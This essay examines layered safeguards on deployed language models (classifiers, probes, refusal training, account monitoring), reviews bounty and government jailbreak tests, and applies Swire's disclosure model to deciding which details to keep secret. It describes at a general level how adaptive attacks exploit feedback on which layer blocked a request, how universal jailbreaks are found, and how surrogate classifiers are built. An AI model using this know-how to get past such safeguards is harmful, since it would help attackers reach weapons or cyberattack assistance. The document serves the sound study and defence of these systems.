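# Security through obscurity and layered defences for deployed language models: the case for and the case against

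## What surrounds a deployed language model, and which parts are kept secret

A large language model is a program that produces text, computer code and other output in response to requests. Companies that offer these models add safeguards meant to stop them from giving harmful help, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. These safeguards include filters, account monitoring, limits on access and training the model to refuse harmful requests. A layered defence stack, which security engineers also call defence in depth, combines several safeguards so that a harmful request must get past all of them.

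Developers describe these stacks chiefly in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models, but they keep many details secret. If a stack's strength depends on attackers not knowing those details, it relies on security through obscurity. Open design, known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs's principle, instead requires a system to stay secure even when outsiders know everything about it except its keys. A system's owner can replace a leaked key much faster than a leaked design.

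### One request on its way through the stack

An engineer might ask a model to write a working exploit for a flaw in her company's web server to convince her managers that the flaw is serious, and an intruder could send the same request in the same words.

The developer knows something about the account before any part of the system processes the request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's most capable model, describes identity checks for people who want advanced cybersecurity help, and restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company can also switch the model to a setting that refuses a broader range of requests for users flagged as potentially high risk. These checks cover the user's identity and the account's history but not the current request, so an intruder with a stolen account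 in good standing passes them, and an honest engineer with an unusual history may not.

The next part is a classifier, a smaller model that reads a request or an answer and decides whether to block it. OpenAI uses a two-tier classifier for Astra. A fast classifier scans every conversation and decides only whether the subject is biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower "safety reasoner" places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar arrangement for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model trained to judge them. The probe is a classifier that takes very little compute and runs on the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Either first tier would flag our engineer's request. That would affect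 her little, since the first tier only escalates requests and many false alarms are therefore tolerable.

The model itself may then refuse. Developers train it to do so by rewarding safe answers, using feedback from people or other models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on filters for Google's models, describes this training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The model can weigh the context of the whole conversation, but it cannot check whether the engineer works where she claims to. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 without its production filters on single harmful requests in seven languages, the model gave a harmless response 96.34% of the time. It refused 0.09% of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. Its failures on harmful requests were concentrated among those framed to look innocent.

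An output classifier examines what the model has produced. In some higher-risk uses of Astra, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity can pause the answer while it is still streaming to the user; a separate check then either blocks the rest or lets it resume. A filter that reads only answers can miss one that looks innocent alone but is harmful beside the question that drew it out. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post on the company's filters trained from written rules, reports that human testers got through less than half as often once a single classifier read both sides of the exchange. That change required 50% more compute, so the company then put a less compute-intensive first stage in front. In current products, one component often does two of the jobs in the textbook sequence of input filter, model and output filter, so that sequence is only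 an approximation.

Some safeguards act after the model has answered. When an account crosses certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and in some cases human review, and may then restrict or ban it. Reviewers can spot patterns that a filter on a single exchange would miss, such as a month of requests that look harmless individually but add up to an attack. But these reviews come late, and a user can make the pattern harder to find by spreading the work over several accounts. OpenAI concedes that enforcement against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" in a field where defenders and attackers do much the same things.

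Another route for the engineer is an access tier that gives vetted users a more permissive version of the same service. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program that removes some blocks, and OpenAI announced before Astra's release that a group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity functions first. On OpenAI's test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the tier for verified defenders. A claim that Astra refuses or helps with a request is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the account's access tier.

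### How the stack errs, and how people test it

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Most classifiers produce a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer picks. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) discusses a model whose filters the company had set more cautiously than in any earlier launch. According to the post, the company deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably benign, a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through.

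*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on Anthropic's newer filters, reports that the older filters refused 0.38% of production traffic. Anthropic says the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over one month on one model. At those rates, the older filters would block 3,800 of every million harmless requests and the newer ones 500. These averages understate how often people in sensitive professions are blocked, because the blocked requests are not spread evenly. People who repair servers, for example, trigger a cybersecurity filter far more often than people who ask about recipes.

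The opposite error is to let a harmful request through, which is what an attacker tries to make happen. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards were meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests, and developers fear it most because an attacker who has found one can reuse it. In tests of Opus 5, Trajectory Labs, a firm under contract to Anthropic, spent roughly 100 hours attacking the safeguards. It completed one of the test tasks with a technique tailored to that task, but found no new universal strategy.

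Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The figure depends heavily on what counts as success. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, ran 3,312 tests on three commercial models and found a rate of 22.6% when they scored each answer as success or failure. When they gave weight to partial leaks of harmful information, the rate for the same answers was 52.7%.

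An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many attempts they can make. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a safeguard that stops one version of an attack tends to stop similar ones, while an attacker who learns from failure does better than the formula predicts. OpenAI reports one of its tests by attacker budget, where the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them.

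An attacker who learns in this way, or who designs an attack with knowledge of the particular defence, carries out an adaptive attack. Tests with a fixed list of old attacks are a poor measure of that threat. On one such list of high-risk biology prompts, Astra without its filters refused 97.3% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. OpenAI expected older models to do badly, because the attackers that generated the prompts had instructions to break GPT models. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, built a layered stack from publicly available models and attacked it on questions about catastrophic weapons. An established attack not designed for layered defences succeeded 0% of the time, while an attack aimed at each layer in turn succeeded 71% of the time, provided the attacker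 could see which layer had blocked a failed attempt.

A person with black-box access to a system sees only its inputs and outputs, while white-box access also reveals its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), code and settings. Much testing is done with access somewhere between the two. Red-teamers, who have the owner's consent to test a system by trying to make it fail, often see more than customers do. OpenAI's internal teams could read Astra's reasoning and the company's unpublished safeguard policies, while outside firms under contract got a "grey-box" interface that showed decisions at different stages of the stack. None of this testing is independent analysis, which is done by people the owner doesn't employ and can't silence.

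### What two developers disclose

The table compares the safeguards section of OpenAI's Astra card with what Anthropic has published about its cybersecurity filters. The Anthropic material comes from the relevant parts of the Opus 5 card, the redeployment post, and a later post listing the uses that the filters on Fable 5 should block or allow.

| Detail | OpenAI, on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 |
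|---|---|---|
| That classifiers exist | Disclosed, with the order in which they act | Disclosed, with the order in which they act |
| What they should block | Examples from each field; the full taxonomy stays internal | Anthropic gives four categories with detailed examples |
| Training data | General description for the model's refusals; almost nothing for the classifiers | General description: harmful exchanges, imitated jailbreaks and attacks by automated red-teamers |
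| Threshold | No figure | No figure; a diagram shows a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models |
| Which layer blocked a request | Contracted testers receive feedback by stage; ordinary customers do not | Anthropic tells Fable 5 users that a block occurred, and promises no detail about the stage |
| When the classifiers last changed | No dates; the card's change log covers edits to the card | Some changes announced, including a new classifier in June 2026; no dated list of versions |

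Both companies disclose the architecture but withhold the settings. Anthropic discloses more about what it intends to block, and OpenAI more about how its layers work with enforcement against accounts. The last row matters because, without a dated list of versions, a researcher who measures a filter in August cannot tell whether the same filter was running in September.

OpenAI also states that its public account is a summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details the company considers unsuitable for publication, including information that attackers could use. Its leadership relied on the internal report when it judged the safeguards sufficient for launch, so outsiders checking that judgement have less information than the people who made it.

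### Secret from whom?

A developer can keep the same detail from attackers, users or researchers, and for different reasons, but people who argue about this practice often treat all secrecy as the same.

The case for keeping details from attackers is the easiest to follow. The attack by McKenzie and colleagues depended on knowing which layer had blocked a request, and they advise developers to hide this by making all refusals look the same and take the same amount of time. A company can follow this advice and still disclose that the layers exist and what they are for.

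Users have other interests. An engineer whose request fails wants to know whether a filter stopped it, whether her account is under suspicion and whom she can ask for a review. OpenAI says that it may move an account "into a more restrictive blocking configuration" and does not say whether it tells the account's owner. Users' interests partly conflict with the provider's, because an attacker can open an account and learn whatever the provider tells all its customers. But telling a user that a request was blocked reveals much less than naming the layer responsible, and publishing a list of forbidden uses reveals less than publishing the threshold. Anthropic even publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that its models receive before a conversation begins, and does not treat their exposure as a security problem.

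A company can treat researchers differently because it can find out who they are and bind them by contract. OpenAI kept its detailed biological threat scenarios out of the card but showed them to selected third parties for comment. Researchers without such an arrangement have to study the system from outside. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju note that the exact defences of commercial models are proprietary, and they inferred the layers from which attacks succeeded and which failed. A company can therefore give some researchers access to its system without giving it to attackers, but the company then chooses who examines the system and on what terms.

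Defenders of current practice argue that serious failures are rarer and harder to cause when an attacker has to get through several imperfect layers and work out the details of each. Critics argue that nobody can rigorously test a complex system that is hidden and keeps changing, and that barring outsiders from analysing systems has led to serious failures before.

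## The case for many layers

Defenders of layered safeguards concede that every safeguard sometimes fails. In the post on its newer filters, Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. The defenders claim that layering safeguards makes failures rarer and harder to cause, but not impossible.

### From accident research to safety frameworks

The argument comes from the study of accidents. The British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, or weaknesses, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. In a hospital, for example, a wrong dose reaches the patient only if the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse all overlook the mistake. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first paper on Anthropic's filters, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) cite Reason's *Human Error*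 (1990) for this analogy. They concede that a single classifier may not be robust and present theirs as slices that complement each other and the language model they protect. Unlike hospital errors, however, attacks are deliberate attempts to line up the holes.

Developers have another reason to adopt layered defences, because their own rules, known as safety frameworks, tie the release of a powerful model to the strength of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's post of February 2025, its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, allows the company to deploy increasingly capable models as long as safeguards reduce the risks to an acceptable level. A jailbreak undoes those safeguards, so the company hoped that better filters would let it release models that had crossed the policy's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

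The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, records that in 2025 multiple developers released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. A framework that requires only acceptable risk suits the layered approach, since layered defences that rarely fail may meet that standard and no safeguard is perfect.

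### The arithmetic

Suppose that a stack has *k* layers, any of which can block a request without the others. Layer *i* misses a share *m*ᵢ of harmful requests and blocks a share *f*ᵢ of harmless ones. If the layers err independently, the whole stack has these error rates:

- share of harmful requests missed = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₖ
- share of harmless requests blocked = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₖ)

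Three layers that each miss 5% of harmful requests together miss 0.05³, or 0.0125%, which is one harmful request in 8,000. A single layer would miss 400 of those 8,000. If each layer also blocks 1% of harmless requests, the three together block 2.97%. Most of the appeal of layering is that going from one layer to three divides the misses by 400 but only roughly triples the false positives.

Both results change if the layers tend to err on the same requests. If all three miss exactly the same harmful requests and block the same harmless ones, the stack misses 5% and blocks 1%, just as one layer would. Real layers share some weaknesses, so the one-in-8,000 figure is too low.

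The formula also doesn't fit every two-part system. In the two-tier classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic use, the first tier can only escalate a request to the second, so a harmful request gets through if either tier misses it. Two tiers that each independently miss 5% of harmful requests would together miss 9.75%. Anyone who counts such a cascade as two layers in Reason's sense will overestimate the protection, unless the first tier escalates almost everything harmful.

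An attacker who needs many answers is also less likely to get them all, because the probabilities multiply. Sharma and colleagues model a weapons project as a series of steps, each of which requires detailed help. Based on the performance of their most successful tester, they gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting one every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. With a universal jailbreak the steps are not independent, since a technique that works on one will probably work on the next, which is why Anthropic concentrates its tests on universal jailbreaks.

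### How Anthropic trained its classifiers

The fullest public evidence for layering comes from Sharma and colleagues' system, which places one classifier before the model and another after it. Training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. The chemistry rules, for instance, permit explanations of common medications but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals.

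The team then used a language model without refusal training to write requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. The team made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another automated process generated new attacks to add to the training data. The team also included many ordinary requests so that the classifiers would learn not to block them. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data without waiting for people to collect examples.

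As the model writes an answer, the output classifier estimates at each token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer if this score passes a threshold. The input classifier, which reads the request first, was trained to catch both harmful requests and attempts to make the answer unreadable to the output classifier. It therefore covers a known weakness of the output classifier, which makes it more useful than a second copy of the same filter.

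### Three tests of the first version

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They tried to make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic described the system's architecture to the participants and told them which of their first answers had passed. They therefore knew more than most attackers would, and any protection they met did not depend on hiding the architecture.

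Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When the graders demanded as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. One report at first seemed to succeed completely, but the classifier had flagged the answer, and a fault in the surrounding software had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens afterwards.

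The prototype achieved this record while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, and no company could sell a product that strict. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that he was disappointed the exercise aimed only at a single universal jailbreak, because a technique that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues report such partial successes, but argue that a novice cannot check the model's answers and so needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step. That reasoning is sound for a long weapons project but weaker for a cyberattack, where one working exploit may be enough.

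The team also measured what each layer added, using a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of these prompts, probably because many participants had heavily altered their questions to get past the filters. Refusal training lowered the rate to about 14%, the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. Each classifier removed most of what had got past the earlier layers, as the Swiss cheese model predicts. But refusal training contributed very little on these prompts, so a stack with three layers may not have three strong ones.

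For the second test, Anthropic built classifiers from a smaller model, gave them a longer list of harmless subjects and reset their thresholds. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. In about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts against a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to produce an answer.

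This system was far more practical than the prototype, but the team had tested it only against generated attacks. Some of those attacks used techniques absent from the training data, which makes the result more convincing. However, the team had chosen its thresholds partly by how well they performed on its own collection of jailbreaks, so the figure may be too favourable.

In the third test, from 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

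Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and patch the weakness those users had found. Both points are fair, but the challenge ended after seven days, and a real attacker could continue for longer.

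### What the successor changed

Further attacks on the first system led to a newer one, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Testers had exploited the fact that one classifier read only requests and the other only answers. Those attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Defenders of layers can count this as a further advantage, since an attacker who gets past the filters receives worse answers. But the loss of capability varies widely between attacks, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that attackers can probably find methods that weaken the model less.

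Anthropic developed the replacement in stages. It replaced the two classifiers with one that read both sides of the conversation, then added a first classifier that used less compute, and finally replaced that added classifier with a probe. The table gives the results for each stage. A "serious flaw" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

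| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious flaws found | Harmless and other production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

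The clearest gain is a saving in computing power. The final system needs 3.5% as much as the first one did, and Anthropic estimates that this adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run the model itself. The paper's headline fortyfold saving compares the final system with the version in the table that uses the most computing power. Much of the saving comes from the probe. The paper estimates that, for one open model, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

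On a like-for-like basis, refusals fell by about a third, much less than the 87% described in Anthropic's post. The post's figure reflects a drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, but when the team rebuilt the first system for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one.

The evidence on robustness favours the final system but rests on very few events. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. If it had been as weak as its predecessor, they would have expected about 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Another reason for caution is that nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-classifier version either, but according to a footnote to that version's results, expert testers outside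 the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The paper also compares how a probe and two separate classifiers scored the same jailbreak attempts. The two classifiers' scores resembled each other more closely than the probe's scores resembled those of the small classifier it was paired with. Combining the probe with that small classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The final system applies this result by having the probe pass about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which bases its decision on a nearly equal mix of the probe's score and a separate classifier's. Layers that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same attacks, so a developer can gain more from a new kind of layer that uses little compute than from another layer of the same kind that uses a lot.

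### How long government testers needed

All the figures above come from the company that built the filters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has attacked the safeguards of several developers with their cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system with a universal jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours and a new technique. The two attacks worked about equally well, so it took roughly forty times as long to get a similar result.

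The Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It says these jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Seven hours is one working day for a specialist, which a well-funded group can easily pay for. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer, and the biological safeguards are chiefly meant to stop novices.

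The Institute says that the improvement followed the deployment of extra layers, and it names new refusal training at OpenAI, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and faster repair of reported jailbreaks. This before-and-after comparison was not a controlled experiment, so it does not prove that the layers caused the improvement. But the Institute also has evidence against the main rival explanation, that more capable models resist attack better. In a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models.

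Xander Davies, whose team at the Institute does this work, draws the same conclusion in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). He attributes the gains to targeted investment by companies and gives further examples of how uneven they are. One model withstood his team for about five hours on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different providers took anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours to break. These differences would be expected if protection comes from layers that a company has built for particular subjects, and they mean that a figure for biology is a poor guide to the rest of a product.

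Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends on the testers' skill and the tricks they already know. His team's methods have improved along with the defences, and he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation could make hours of expert labour a poor guide to what an attack requires.

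### What delay is worth

If every set of layered defences eventually fails, its value lies in deterring some attackers and slowing down others. Anthropic claimed in 2025 that its classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak, but that the few which got through would take far more effort to discover. It recommended using other defences alongside them. Sharma and colleagues mention monitoring for new jailbreaks and quickly fixing any that are found. Both are more useful when attacks take longer, because the company has more chances to notice a long series of failed attempts.

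The UK AI Security Institute makes a broader version of this argument. The cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so a dangerous ability that only the leading systems have today will later appear in cheaper ones, some of them without safeguards. Strong defences on the leading systems can create a gap between when defenders learn of an ability and when malicious actors can use it. The Institute calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", and it helps only if governments and companies use it to prepare.

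The gap also depends on every provider whose models have the ability in question. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested four leading models with 1,500 attacks on each, built from publicly documented techniques. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one on those models above $14,200. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum that does not show a model to be secure, but the comparison supports the claim that good safeguards make jailbreaks much more expensive to find. One company's safeguards can achieve only so much, however, because an attacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can take the same request to a competitor.

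## The case for keeping the details secret

An attacker has to learn something about how a filter works to get past it reliably. Defenders of secrecy want this to take more time and effort. Their strongest argument is that secrecy adds one more imperfect layer to safeguards that already work.

### Secrecy as an added layer

Miessler, in *Disambiguation of Security and Obscurity*, asks readers to imagine an armoured soldier in an area full of snipers. The armour is equally strong under an orange safety vest or a cloaking device, but the soldier is in more danger in the vest. Bodyguards use the same idea when they vary the route of the person they protect, which doesn't replace an armoured car but makes an ambush harder to plan.

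In the analogy, the soldier still has armour if the cloaking device fails. A company that follows this reasoning therefore also needs filters that would work reasonably well after a leak. Participants in Anthropic's first bug bounty knew the architecture and still found no universal jailbreak, which is some evidence that this is possible.

Secrecy can protect a chat service more than it protects software that people install on their own computers. The model and its filters run on the company's machines, so an attacker has to send every attempt through an account. Each attempt takes time or money, and repeated blocked requests may lead to a ban. An attacker with a copy of the filters could test millions of variations privately and send only the one that passed, so the company would not see the failed attempts.

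### Why a classifier differs from a cipher

*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why cryptographers would rather rely on a secret key than on a secret algorithm. First, people can use different keys at different times and places, so one lost key does limited damage, whereas an algorithm is hard to vary. Second, the owner of a random key can calculate how much work it would take to guess it, but nobody can do this for a secret algorithm.

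A classifier has no key in this sense. An attacker wants to know which requests it blocks and which it lets through, and the company can't publish that boundary and keep the system safe by withholding a small random number. The Princeton post describes a military problem with the same structure. A navy can't encrypt a troopship crossing an ocean, so it hides the route. The post defends this kind of secrecy only where no better option exists, and defenders of secret classifiers can argue that classifiers meet that condition.

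The argument gives a company a reason to hide a classifier's decision rule, but it doesn't show that hiding the rule works well. A hidden rule lacks both advantages of a cryptographic key. A leak may affect every user of the service until the company retrains the classifier, and the company cannot calculate in advance how long an attacker would need to infer the rule from the outside.

Researchers have tried to give classifiers something closer to a changeable key. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, lists several ways to hide information from an attacker:

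- collecting training data at unpredictable times and places
- using classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer, such as combinations of several
- denying access to the classifier and its training data
- randomising the classifier's output, so that each answer is a less reliable clue

These measures target attackers who send many queries and use the answers to build a surrogate, which imitates the hidden classifier and lets them practise their attacks. The survey calls it an open question how much harder randomisation makes it to build a good surrogate, and warns that defences based on obscurity may not always help.

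### Swire's four situations

The law professor Peter Swire, who had worked on computer security policy in the Clinton White House, offered a way to decide such cases in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He starts from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire reconciles them by arguing that disclosure has two separate effects, whose sizes differ from case to case.

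Disclosure helps attackers by pointing them to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. It also helps defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness and alerting more of them to it. Each effect can be large or small, which gives four situations. The last column of the table shows how each applies to a chat service.

| Swire's name for the situation | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Possible example from a chat service |
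|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Small | Large | The list of subjects the filters should block |
| Military | Large | Small | The exact score at which a filter blocks |
| Information sharing | Large | Large | A new jailbreak that works on several companies' models |
| Public domain | Small | Small | The fact that the service has filters |

Disclosure makes sense in the open source situation and secrecy in the military one. In the information sharing situation, the defender wants to tell other defenders without telling attackers. It can do this only if it can distinguish the two groups. In the public domain, the choice makes little difference to security.

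A reader, David Byrden, objected to the framing in a message that Farber (2004) forwarded to a mailing list under the title *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*. Byrden pointed out that supporters of disclosure do not recommend disclosing everything. His objection improves the model when it is applied to a chat service. Details of a single classifier can belong in different rows of the table, so the model can't be used to decide whether the company should disclose its safeguards as a whole.

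### What makes a secret last

Swire also uses how closely each attack resembles a first attack to explain why computer security often falls outside the military row. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), illustrates this with a pit covered by leaves.

A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may well fall in, so the secret is very effective against a first attack. It is much less effective against a second, since anyone who survives will walk around the pit next time. The secret's value therefore depends on how many attempts attackers make, how much they learn from each, and whether they can share what they learn. A trespasser who falls in may be able to radio friends, who may post the location on the internet. People who have never visited the property then know as much as someone who has been there many times.

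The defender can respond by changing the defences. Several pits are better than one, a point Swire connects with defence in depth. Filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times is better still, because even a perfect map of last week's pits is then useless and each attack is again something like a first attack.

Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera. Someone who falls into a pit discovers it, but a trespasser can walk past a camera many times without learning that it is there. Surveillance can therefore stay secret through repeated attacks, as long as the defender does not reveal it, for instance by publishing the pictures.

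Swire's model has no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how strongly these variables interact. If each attempt reveals 0.1% of whatever the attacker does not yet know about a filter, about 37% of the secret remains after 1,000 attempts. If ten attackers make 1,000 attempts each and pool what they learn, less than 0.01% remains. But if each attempt reveals only 0.01%, the lone attacker still lacks about 90% of the secret and the group about 37%. Real learning will not follow such a smooth curve, but a defender who underestimates the rate of learning tenfold could expect a secret to last when it will soon be worthless.

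The security specialist Adam Shostack made this criticism in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), when Swire's paper came out. He argued that the amount attackers learn, which Swire calls *L*, is harder to estimate than Swire allowed. A defender who underestimates *L* will wrongly assume that attackers need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed in a comment that *L* is often hard to estimate.

### Applying the model to a chat service

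If a company hides the classifier that screens its chat service for weapons-related requests, the secrecy works well against a first attack, because an outsider who doesn't know what the classifier responds to cannot design an attack around it. McKenzie and colleagues found that an attack adapted to each layer was far more successful than a general one, which suggests that such knowledge is valuable.

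Secrecy is less useful when attackers can make many attempts. Swire's main examples of systems that people can easily attack repeatedly are firewalls, mass-market software and encryption, and a public chat service resembles them. Anthropic's public challenge showed that attempts can add up quickly. A commercial service can charge for attempts and ban accounts, but it cannot limit every user to one try.

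In 2004, the security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire gave a partial answer, replying that this is not so when the program runs on somebody else's system and access is not continuous (Aitel 2004, in *Security & Obscurity*). A chat service is such a program, so the company has some control over how often a given person can attack it. How much control depends on how easily a banned attacker can open another account.

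How quickly attackers learn is the most uncertain input. If the company shows only whether it blocked a request, an attacker gets at most one yes-or-no answer per attempt and may need many to locate the classifier's boundary. If the company also shows which layer blocked the request, the attacker learns faster. An experienced attacker who can guess how the classifier was probably trained also learns more from each answer. The company can measure how quickly its hired testers learn, but it can't measure this for attackers it never meets.

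Attackers also share jailbreaks. When the UK AI Security Institute broke one system in ten minutes, it used a universal jailbreak that was already public. Some attackers will keep a good jailbreak to themselves, since publishing it invites the company to fix it, and outsiders can't tell how many do.

The provider's best advantage is that it can change the defences. A company that sells packaged software has to persuade its customers to install an update, but a chat service can replace a classifier for everyone at once. However, a retrained classifier may keep many of its predecessor's blind spots, in which case attackers can still use what they learned about the old one. Frequent changes also cause problems for researchers when the company doesn't announce them, a complaint made in *Position* (2025), a paper critical of research on attacks against language models.

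Swire's camera example suggests that the case for secrecy is stronger for the rules of account monitoring than for the rules of a filter that interrupts the conversation. A filter reveals something each time it blocks an answer, as the pit does, while a classifier that silently flags an account for later review reveals nothing until the company acts on the flag. An attacker who knew what triggers a review could stay just below the threshold.

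The other half of the model is how much disclosure would help defenders. Swire concludes that it helps them most when there are many outside users to protect, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and no hierarchy to make them adopt a fix. A chat service meets few of these conditions, since one company controls the classifier, knows who its engineers are and can order a repair. Outsiders may still help by noticing flaws that the company's staff miss. The value of that help depends on how much better a large group of outsiders is at finding flaws than the company's employees and contractors, and it is as hard to estimate as *L*.

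The exact threshold probably belongs in the military row, because an attacker could use it and few defenders outside the company could. A description of how the layers fit together is harder to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one, which suggests they expect it to help attackers only a little.

### Whose side is Swire on?

Some of Swire's arguments support critics of secret safeguards. He argued that deception is especially ineffective when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from their attempts and tell each other what they found. These conditions all hold at least partly for chat services. The 2001 draft adds that a company with monopoly power will probably hide more about its system than is good for society, and that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to do the same.

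But Swire does not support a general rule against secrecy. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) told a mailing list of security specialists that he wanted to find out how far Kerckhoffs's principle extends beyond cryptography. He wrote that he had tried to show a series of settings in which "no security through obscurity" is probably wrong. Anyone who cites the model for or against secrecy therefore has to show whether the service in question has the features that make secrecy weak.

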